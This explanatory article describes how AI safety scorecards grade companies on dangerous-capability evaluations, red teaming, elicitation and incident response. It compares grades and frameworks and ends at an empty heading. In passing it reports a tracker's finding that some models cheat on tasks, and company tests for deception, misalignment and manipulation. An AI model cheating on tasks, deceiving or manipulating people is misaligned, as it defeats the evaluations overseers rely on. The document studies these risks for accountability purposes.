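# How AI safety scorecards judge companies' dangerous-capability testing, red teaming and incident response

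## What is an AI safety scorecard, and what do its testing and incident criteria ask?

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison that grades several AI companies against the same list of safety criteria. Most of the companies develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models near the top of current capability, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Scorecards often call each criterion an indicator. Each indicator has a definition and a file of evidence for each company. One indicator, for instance, is whether the company pays outsiders who report flaws in its models. Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies publish.

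Non-profit organisations and academics publish most of the scorecards, though one person ran a well-known one alone. They write for legislators, journalists, customers and members of the public who care how AI companies behave but cannot inspect the models themselves. They also write for the companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues hoped in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* that a public comparison would encourage a "race to the top".

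The criteria range from user privacy to the treatment of whistleblowers. Those on testing and incidents cover whether a company checks a new model for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders attack and examine it, and can react when something goes wrong.

### The main scorecards

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), or FLI Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition is the fourth since late 2024. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven outside experts gives the grades. The previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025 and covered eight companies. The July 2026 edition added the French company Mistral and an indicator on harmful incidents and how companies handled them.

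SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only the text of the safety policies that companies publish. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI applied 65 criteria, with 0% for a principle that the policy does not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for one of its own domains but leaves the scoring to its panel.

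One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, produced AI Lab Watch. He announced a rebuilt version in May 2025 in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), where he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. By July, the site graded seven companies in seven categories and gave risk assessment the most weight (AI Lab Watch, 2025). He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so it covers none of the models released since.

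The oldest of the four is the review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published around the UK's AI summit of November 2023. Fifteen researchers scored the policies that six companies had released for the summit. Stein-Perlman co-wrote the review, which suggests how small this field is.

| Scorecard | Publisher | Dates | Companies covered | Object graded | Output |
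|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI Index | Future of Life Institute | Four editions, late 2024 to July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Policies, tests, model performance, incidents and governance | Letter grades by domain and overall |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Latest update July 2026 | Companies with a published safety policy, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Text of the policy | Percentages |
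| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Rebuilt May 2025; unmaintained since September 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek | Public information on what companies do and plan | Weighted percentages |
| Leverhulme scoring | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Once, autumn 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Policies written for the UK summit | Percentages and letter grades |

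Two similar projects measure different things from safety scorecards. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades how much a company discloses. The Brazilian magazine Exame pointed out in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos em um ano* (2026) that a good system can come with poor disclosure, and vice versa. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the start-up Gray Swan, tests the models directly on 17 benchmarks. In a test of models' tendency to cheat, one OpenAI model cheated on 0.8% of tasks and one Google DeepMind model on 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A company could do well on such a tracker without having published a safety policy.

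### Basic concepts

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or guiding a novice through work on a pathogen. Similarly, the maker of a cleaning product needs to know whether it gives off poisonous gas when mixed with bleach, even though the maker doesn't intend that use.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave. For example, a shop could red team its guards by paying a stranger to try to leave with unpaid goods. In AI red teaming, people or other models try disguised or persistent requests to get the target model to produce something it should refuse.

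In external testing, people outside the company test the model, usually before release. In an independent review, outsiders check whether the company ran its own tests soundly and interpreted the results correctly. Asking a second doctor to read an existing X-ray is like an independent review, while having another hospital take a new X-ray is closer to external testing.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, meaning a level of capability or risk that calls for stronger safeguards. Schools in cold countries set similar thresholds for snow before winter, when nobody is under pressure to stay open. For example, buses might stop at ten centimetres and the school might close at twenty. AI frameworks are often vaguer, and the Future of Life Institute criticises some for lacking quantitative thresholds.

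A system card, or model card, is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Like the leaflet in a box of medicine, it is written by the company that makes the product.

Incident response covers the plans, powers and actions a company uses to detect, contain, report and correct a safety failure. A food company that learns there is glass in its jam traces the batch, recalls it, informs the authorities and repairs the machine. An AI company might close an account, withdraw the model, or return users to an earlier version (a rollback).

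### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

People in the field define terms such as "evaluation", "red teaming" and "audit" in different ways. Apollo Research, a start-up that tests AI models for deception, proposed definitions in a comment to NIST, the US standards agency. It defines an evaluation as any systematic measurement of a property of an AI system, which may be a capability (what the system can do) or a propensity (how likely the system is to do it across different settings). Under these definitions, red teaming and benchmarking are both kinds of evaluation. An audit is broader, since it includes evaluations and also examines the company's governance and its compliance with rules.

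If a red team gets a model to write one working piece of malicious software, it has shown that the model can do so but has learned little about how often this would happen in ordinary use. A benchmark of several hundred fixed requests measures how often the model writes such software, but only for requests of that sort. An auditor would want both results, and would also check whether the company ran the tests its own policy requires and who had the authority to stop a release.

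When a red team finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack it or the testers may have missed it. Apollo Research notes that testers often cannot tell which with current methods. A low test score is poor evidence of safety if the testers made little effort to bring out the model's full ability through tools, computing time, prompting or further training. Scorecards therefore include criteria on this effort, which is called elicitation.

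### Promise, practice and outcome

A criterion can grade what a company promises, what it did for a particular model, or what happened afterwards. For example, a framework that commits the company to test every new model for hacking ability is a promise. A system card that reports the hacking tests the company ran on one model and their results is evidence of practice. If a criminal later uses that model to steal a hospital's records, the theft and the company's handling of it are outcomes.

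SaferAI's ratings grade what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced SaferAI's July 2025 scores for open-ended red teaming, which means searching for risks that nobody listed in advance. The criteria are an adequate method, enough time and access to the model, and suitable expertise. OpenAI scored 3%, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero. Because the scores are based on the framework's text, a zero doesn't show that a company did no red teaming.

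The Leverhulme scoring also mainly assessed promises, because the researchers worked from policy documents, although some of those documents described existing practice, such as Amazon's physical security at data centres. AI Lab Watch focused more on practice. Its risk assessment category covered whether companies run evaluations and experiments on dangerous capabilities, but another category covered planning.

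The FLI Index grades published policies in its Safety Frameworks domain. Its Risk Assessment domain, which holds most of the testing criteria, grades "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". Its Current Harms domain is meant to capture outcomes, but only one of its nine indicators, Major Safety Incidents & Response, records harmful events and the company's response. Four others are benchmark scores, which describe how a model behaves under test. The institute accepts that this domain probably understates real harm. The Information Sharing domain includes an indicator on reporting serious incidents to governments, which covers both promises and track record.

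### Where the criteria came from

Most of the testing criteria began as promises by companies. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test new systems both internally and with outsiders before release, and make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities.

That October, the UK government's more detailed *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out 42 practices in nine categories. Six companies published their policies the same day, at the government's request. When Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared the policies with the practices, Anthropic scored highest, at 82%, and Meta lowest, at 48%. No company met the practice on preparing for worst-case misuse, which includes being able to roll back or withdraw a model quickly. Every company met the practice "Conduct research to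 advance AI safety", and the reviewers thought this might mean the wording was too broad. Loosely worded criteria are still a problem for scorecards because every company can meet them.

At that point only Anthropic had published a policy tying safeguards to capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea earlier in 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one. METR found nine elements that recur in them:

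| Element | What the framework contains | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access to dangerous capabilities and on their use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
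| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that don't underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating | How the company will revise the policy | 12 |

The counts show which elements are present but not how strong they are. Where thresholds exist, they most often concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In the version METR quotes, OpenAI's framework had a "High" biological threshold for models that give novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, and it required safeguards before such models were released. A "Critical" threshold required safeguards even during development.

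Full elicitation is the least common of the nine elements. Without it, the thresholds are much less useful, because a company that tests weakly may not notice that a model has crossed one. Incident response is not among the nine. The halting conditions have also weakened since METR's count. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the elements have become law, for example in California.

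### One model, from training to incident

A hypothetical company is about to train a model named Heron and has already published a safety framework with thresholds for biology and hacking. All of SaferAI's criteria apply at this stage, as do the four indicators in the FLI Index's Safety Frameworks domain, which cover how the company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process.

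The company starts its dangerous-capability evaluations during training. To elicit Heron's capabilities, testers use a helpful-only version, which has had no refusal training, because refusals would hide much of what the model can do. They give it software tools and plenty of computing time. They also run an uplift trial, a controlled experiment in which some volunteers attempt a safe stand-in for a harmful task with Heron's help and others without it. The FLI Index has one indicator each for the evaluations, the elicitation and uplift trials.

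Heron can now write code well enough that the company's engineers begin to use it. This internal deployment can start well before the model's public release. The relevant indicator is whether the company has technical controls to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour by a model in internal use. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use.

As the release approaches, outside experts get access to Heron and a red team attacks its safeguards. Another outside group reviews the company's own hacking tests and judges whether the tests support the company's conclusions. The FLI Index grades the outside access and the review of the tests separately. It covers attacks on the model under risk identification, external testing and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and has no indicator named red teaming. The company then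 compares the results with its thresholds, decides to release Heron, and publishes a system card. Graders will take much of their evidence about Heron from that card.

Some weeks later, a criminal gets past the safeguards and uses Heron to break into a hospital's network. The company has to notice, close the account, decide whether to restrict Heron or roll it back, and inform the authorities. The indicators on incident reporting and major incidents apply here. If the company retrains Heron to close the gap, it has to repeat much of the testing because the model has changed. The frameworks METR compared typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

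## How is evidence turned into a grade?

For the FLI Index, expert reviewers read a file on each company and use their judgement to give it letter grades. SaferAI scores dozens of narrow criteria and adds up the results using fixed weights, as AI Lab Watch did with its own list of actions.

### Collecting evidence for the FLI Index

The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: ten in Information Sharing, nine in Current Harms, six in Risk Assessment, and four each in Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability. The Future of Life Institute picks indicators for which it can find evidence that distinguishes companies, so it leaves out some important practices. For example, it doesn't grade what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

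The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from system cards, research papers, policies, blog posts and executives' public statements. The staff also used benchmark results, press reports and assessments by other research organisations. They cannot check what a company reports about itself, so they have to assume it is true.

They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing and internal deployment. This edition's survey was the first to ask about each outside tester's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered both surveys in 2025. A reply can settle a question that public documents leave open. The staff found no public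 mention of outside testing before release at DeepSeek, whereas Z.ai stated in the survey that it had commissioned none.

The staff then arrange everything in grading sheets, one for each domain. For each indicator, the sheet has a definition, the reason it matters, any related laws or standards, and a column of findings for each company. In the Risk Assessment sheet, the columns refer to particular models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic and GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. Where the staff found nothing, they write "Not Mentioned".

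The staff make some judgements in preparing the sheets, before any reviewer sees them. For example, they recorded the score Z.ai had published for its model on CyberGym, a public test of finding software vulnerabilities, in the row on hacking risk. But they added that the score had nothing to do with risk assessment, presumably because Z.ai had presented it as an achievement. The staff also summarise Chinese regulation for the reviewers, since Chinese companies work under binding rules and make fewer voluntary promises than American companies.

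### From letters to numbers

The seven volunteer reviewers are professors of machine learning and specialists in AI governance. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise. They give each company one letter grade for the whole domain and may add a short justification. For example, a reviewer of Risk Assessment reads the findings on all six indicators for OpenAI and gives a single grade.

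The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. One reviewer might care most about outside testing while another barely counts it. To keep the reviewers roughly consistent, the institute gives them a scale for each domain. The scale for Risk Assessment, paraphrased, is:

| Grade | The company's tests | Outside scrutiny | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete and as good as current methods allow; valid and repeatable | Independent review | No potential for them |
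| B | Solid, with good validity and elicitation | Limited | Well under control |
| C | Incomplete, with uneven validity or elicitation | Little | Mostly under control |
| D | Scattered and weak | None | Poorly controlled |
| F | Nothing credible | None | Uncontrolled |

Each company is graded against fixed standards, so all nine could in principle get an A. On a strict reading, none could have got one in July 2026, because the staff found no independent review of safety evaluations at any of them. The scale also combines the quality of a company's tests with the danger of its model. If a company tests very well and finds that its model could cause serious harm, the quality of its testing points to an A but the model's danger points to a lower grade. The reviewers have to decide such cases themselves.

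The institute converts the letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade averages. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. It then averages the reviewers' grades in each domain to get the domain score, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Suppose three reviewers grade Risk Assessment for the company that built Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section. They give it a B+, a C+ and a D+, which are worth 3.3, 2.3 and 1.3. The average is 2.3, so the company gets a C+. It would get the same grade if all three reviewers gave it a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or differed widely.

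Say the company's other five domain scores are 2.7, 2.3, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The six scores add up to 13.3, and dividing by six gives an overall score of 2.22, which is a C.

The company now overhauls its testing, and all three reviewers give it an A for Risk Assessment, which raises the domain score from 2.3 to 4.0. Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, so that score rises by 1.7 ÷ 6, or about 0.28, to 2.50, a C+. The same gain would take Anthropic from 2.66 to 2.94, a B-, which is higher than any overall grade the institute has given so far. For a real company the gain could be a little smaller, because a published C+ can stand for any score from 2.3 to just under 2.7.

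That is a small gain for what may be the most expensive improvement in the index, since an A in Risk Assessment would probably require uplift trials, stronger elicitation and independent reviewers with deep access. A company would gain the same 0.28 from an equal rise in Information Sharing, where several indicators measure only whether it has published a document or signed a voluntary code.

Both rounds of averaging also let good grades make up for bad ones. Google DeepMind has a D in Existential Safety and a C overall. If a company's worst domain set its overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a D+, Google DeepMind would have a D, and the other six would fail.

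The institute appears to round scores down when it converts them back into letters. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but Anthropic got a C+. xAI's 0.65 counts as an F because a D- starts at 0.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the institute's tables, though one passage of the full report lists it as a C+.

### Grades across four editions

The Future of Life Institute has changed the companies, indicators and reviewers in every edition of its AI Safety Index. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, covered six companies and had seven reviewers. It used 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The overall grades below for that edition come from the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test*.

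For December 2024, the table gives only overall grades and omits the grade for Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Later columns give the overall grade first and the Risk Assessment grade second. A dash means the edition did not cover the company.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ / C+ | C+ / B | C+ / C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C / C | C+ / B | C / C+ |
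| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- / C- | C / C+ | C / C+ |
| Meta | F | D / D | D / D | D+ / D+ |
| xAI | D- | D / F | D / D | F / D- |
| Z.ai | | F / F | D / D+ | D- / F |
| DeepSeek | – | F / F | D / D | F / F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- / D | D- / F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F / F |
| *Companies* | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Most of the recent changes to the indicators were outside Risk Assessment. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, because it couldn't repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and added three indicators on voluntary commitments. The two indicators added in July 2026, on major incidents and military use, are both in Current Harms. Risk Assessment has kept the same six indicators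 since July 2025, so its grades are the easiest to compare over time, but each edition grades companies on their testing of their current flagship models. Anthropic's December 2025 grade was for its testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its July 2026 grade was for Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's overall score has hardly moved in the last three editions (2.64, 2.67 and 2.66), while its Risk Assessment grade went from C+ to B and back to C+. Between the last two editions, its grades fell in Risk Assessment and Information Sharing but rose in the other four domains, and the changes cancelled out. The domain grade is therefore a better guide to testing than the overall grade, which can hide a sizeable drop.

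OpenAI's overall grade, by contrast, fell from C+ to C, though its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. If one of a domain's seven reviewers lowers a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score falls by 1 ÷ 42, or 0.02. With three reviewers in the domain, it falls by 0.06. OpenAI's drop of 0.03 is therefore about what one reviewer could cause by changing their mind about one domain. Two reviewers also left the panel between these editions and a new one joined, so the lower grade is almost no evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

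xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, with lower grades in four of the six domains, which is harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek's score fell by a similar amount, from 1.02 to 0.47, after rising by more than that in the previous edition. Such large swings within a year could reflect changes at DeepSeek, but with so little published evidence about the company, they may have more to do with how reviewers chose to grade missing information.

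### SaferAI's weighted criteria

SaferAI's ratings leave less to the scorer's overall impression. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and applies it to twelve companies' safety frameworks. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They are deliberately demanding, and the researchers describe them as an aspiration beyond current practice in AI.

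The 65 criteria form a tree. At the top are four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total:

- Risk identification covers how the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would trigger a response.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a model is safe.
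- Risk governance covers who decides, who checks the decision and what the public learns about it.

SaferAI divides the dimensions into groups and the groups into individual criteria, then weights each part by its judgment of that part's importance. Every criterion has a checklist. For example, one criterion is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. The scorers look for a clear statement of this tolerance for each type of risk. A company could express it as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario in words.

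Scorers choose from 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework gets 10% if the company barely acknowledges the matter and 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps. The values are closer together at the ends because the researchers thought the difference between nothing and almost nothing needed more precision than differences in the middle.

SaferAI's scores depend heavily on wording, so a company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". For some criteria, a company can do either of two things, such as conduct a thorough evaluation itself or have outsiders conduct one, and SaferAI counts whichever scores higher.

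One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. The researchers scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and for each of the 780 scores they published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. An outsider who disagrees with a score can therefore find the sentence that led to it. FLI publishes all the evidence for its Index, but a reader cannot trace a particular grade, such as a C+, back to particular findings.

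SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also covered system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues dropped these because they may describe something a company did only once, because some companies publish far more than others, and because system cards vary in depth even within one company. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but the researchers could not tell whether it was a lasting practice or an abandoned experiment. As a result, a strong system card can raise a company's Risk Assessment grade in the FLI Index without raising its SaferAI rating.

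Fixed weights make it possible to calculate what a single improvement is worth. In SaferAI's weighting of July 2025, open-ended red teaming by the company's own staff carried 70% of the weight in its group. The group carried 20% of risk identification, and risk identification carried 25% of the total. Suppose a company that scored 0% on this criterion rewrites its framework and earns 100%. Its total rises by

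0.70 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. A vaguer commitment that earned 25% would add only 0.9 points.

Stelling and colleagues still gave each dimension 25% in their later study. They say SaferAI keeps its methodology fixed so that scores remain comparable over time. The 3.5-point result should therefore still hold, unless SaferAI changed the 70% or the 20% when it updated its ratings in July 2026.

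Nobody can do the same calculation for an indicator in the FLI Index, because the reviewers choose their own weights. If a reviewer weighted the six Risk Assessment indicators equally, each would count for one sixth of the domain and 1/36 of that reviewer's contribution to the overall grade. Raising one of them from an F to an A would then add about 0.11 points out of a possible 4.3.

Like SaferAI, AI Lab Watch combined its judgments into a weighted percentage, but it used evidence similar to the FLI Index's. Stein-Perlman listed actions that an AI company ought to take and judged from public information how far each company had taken them. He could give credit for work that a company had done without promising it in a framework. However, the weights reflected one person's view of which actions matter most, whereas the FLI Index averages several people's views and SaferAI had other researchers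 check its scores.

### Twelve frameworks and the peer ceiling

In the SaferAI study, the total scores of the twelve frameworks ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
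| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
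| *Peer ceiling* | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

No company reached 50% in any dimension. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. A company that takes SaferAI's advice would naturally do better on SaferAI's criteria, so the result doesn't prove that they favoured G42. The study also predates some important revisions, including Anthropic's replacement in February 2026 of the May 2025 policy that the study covers.

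Most of the frameworks shared several weaknesses. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most scored near zero on finding risks that nobody had listed in advance. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

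Low scores on a demanding test could mean that the test is unrealistic, so the researchers calculated a peer ceiling. For each criterion, they took the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved, then combined these scores using the usual weights. If one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 60%, their totals would be 40% and 30%. The peer ceiling would be 70%, which is what a company would score if it copied the better practice on each criterion.

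A company that combined the strongest commitments from the twelve real frameworks would score 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic's total. Competitors have already made these commitments, so it is harder to dismiss them as impractical. The calculation assumes that one company could adopt them all together. It also doesn't show how much safer the company would become, because the researchers only assume that better frameworks go with lower risk.

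The ceiling varies a lot between dimensions. In risk governance it is 75%, against a median of 20%, so for most criteria at least one company has written down a good approach that the others have not followed. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries. In risk analysis and evaluation the ceiling is only 39%, so a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still fall far short of SaferAI's standard. To meet it, the company would have to develop methods for measuring and limiting AI risk that no company in the study had yet put in its framework.

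## How do scorecards judge tests for dangerous capabilities?

Three of the six indicators in the FLI Index's Risk Assessment domain concern tests that the company runs itself:

- *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* covers whether the company systematically tests a model for dangerous abilities before release. The priority areas are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that speeds up AI research, and deception or misaligned goals.
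- *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* covers how clearly the company explains its methods for bringing out the model's full ability.
- *Human Uplift Trials* covers whether the company runs controlled experiments with people and publishes the methods and findings. To measure the worst case, the model should have no safety filters.

The elicitation indicator scores what companies explain, so a company that tried hard to draw out its model's capabilities in testing but wrote nothing about it would get no credit. The Future of Life Institute also applies the evaluations indicator only to models released outside the company, because companies disclose too little about internal use. It graded Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.7 rather than Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model whose release Anthropic had restricted.

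The institute's staff found detailed reports for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a short one for xAI. They found no account of any dangerous-capability test for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral's Mistral Large 3. For GLM-5, they recorded little more than that Z.ai had released the same version it last tested, with no details of the tests. These last four companies all got an F for Risk Assessment, regardless of any tests they may have run privately.

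### Biological and chemical weapons

No company can responsibly test whether its model helps someone make a real weapon, so they all use substitute tests. A common one is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while CB-2 concerns new weapons. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get Opus 4.7 to help with catastrophic scenarios. They found it good at drawing together published research, but weak at anything that needed a new approach and overconfident about whether steps would work. Anthropic also ran the VCT, long virology tasks, attempts to evade the checks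 on orders for synthetic DNA, and tasks in designing biological sequences. It concluded that Opus 4.7 was below CB-2. It reached no firm conclusion on CB-1, because it thought it hard to be confident about any model, but it applied the safeguards anyway.

OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its High category, which is below Critical and requires safeguards before release. It had set numerical thresholds in advance for the tests closest to Critical, which cover designing biological molecules and doing laboratory work autonomously, and GPT-5.5 did not reach them. The model did beat the baselines on some tests of knowledge. OpenAI also gave one of its tests, which has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, to twelve people with PhDs. An expert at the 80th percentile scored only 36.4%, so a model could beat most experts on this test and still get most of the questions wrong.

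Meta reasoned much as Anthropic did. Muse Spark scored too high on Meta's tests for the company to rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon, though the tests didn't prove that it would. Meta rated the model "high risk" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, and its framework allows release at the lower level. The release therefore depended on how well the safeguards work, which the capability tests don't measure.

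Google DeepMind, by contrast, placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below both the critical capability level and the lower alert threshold that its framework sets for each level as an early warning. It acknowledged that the model could give highly accurate and actionable information, but judged that the instructions for critical stages were not new or complete enough to significantly help someone with low to medium resources. The evidence included multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and scenarios in which experts compared the model with what they could find on the web.

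xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 on biological knowledge, protocol troubleshooting, cloning and chemistry, and found them similar to Grok 4's. It assigned no risk level, so a reader can't tell what score would have led xAI to add safeguards or hold the model back.

Some of the disagreement comes from where each company puts the burden of proof. Anthropic and Meta added safeguards because they couldn't rule out the danger. Google DeepMind based its decision on whether its testers had found that the model gave significant help. A reviewer who grades both approaches has no common threshold to measure them against.

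### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's framework had no cyberattack threshold that applied to Opus 4.7, so the model's hacking tests led to no formal decision. Anthropic judged the model about as capable as Opus 4.6, and disclosed that it had experimented during training with ways to reduce hacking ability. In one test, the model tried to exploit 50 kinds of crash in the Firefox browser, with five attempts at each. It gained partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, but did much worse than Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a person more than ten hours. The model completed about five hours' worth.

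OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High but below Critical here too. In the most informative test, the model had a great deal of computing time for an open-ended search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. This is closer to the feared event than a quiz about hacking. GPT-5.5 made progress but could not produce a complete working attack by itself, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for not rating the model Critical.

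Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical capability level. It tested the model on 50 challenges and on a newer, harder set that simulates attacks from start to finish. Deep Think mode, which uses more computing time for reasoning, did significantly worse than the ordinary mode, so a company that tested only this supposedly stronger mode would have underestimated its model.

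Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk "moderate" because it didn't expect the model to change the threat from network break-ins, large-scale exploitation or fraud. xAI reported results on two benchmarks for Grok 4.1 and again assigned no risk level.

### Other risks

The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found about the remaining risks for the graded models. Meta covered AI research and misalignment together under "loss of control".

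| Company | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Below threshold | Risk "very low", but higher than before Mythos Preview | Tested; no threshold |
| OpenAI | Below High | Tested; no evidence of high-severity problems | Nothing found |
| Google DeepMind | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold |
| Meta | Risk "moderate or lower" | Risk "moderate or lower" | Nothing found |
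| xAI | Nothing found | Deception tested; no threshold | Tested with misalignment; no threshold |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |

Similar entries can rest on different evidence. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold for AI research based on its average score on a research engineering benchmark. Anthropic ran comparable tasks on Opus 4.7 but treated them as background. It relied instead on whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress, and on a senior official's judgement of whether the model could replace its researchers. The official formed that judgement by talking to staff and observing their work. This kind of evidence may be better than a benchmark, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

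Google DeepMind tested for manipulation in a study with human participants. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the odds of changing people's beliefs by a factor of up to 3.6 compared with a baseline without AI. Its predecessor had reached the same figure, and the company judged both models to be below the alert threshold.

One of the index's reviewers criticised the whole approach for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not discussing how companies choose which risks to test. This criticism applies to the table, because a company could fill in every cell without testing for the harm that matters most.

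### Why elicitation matters

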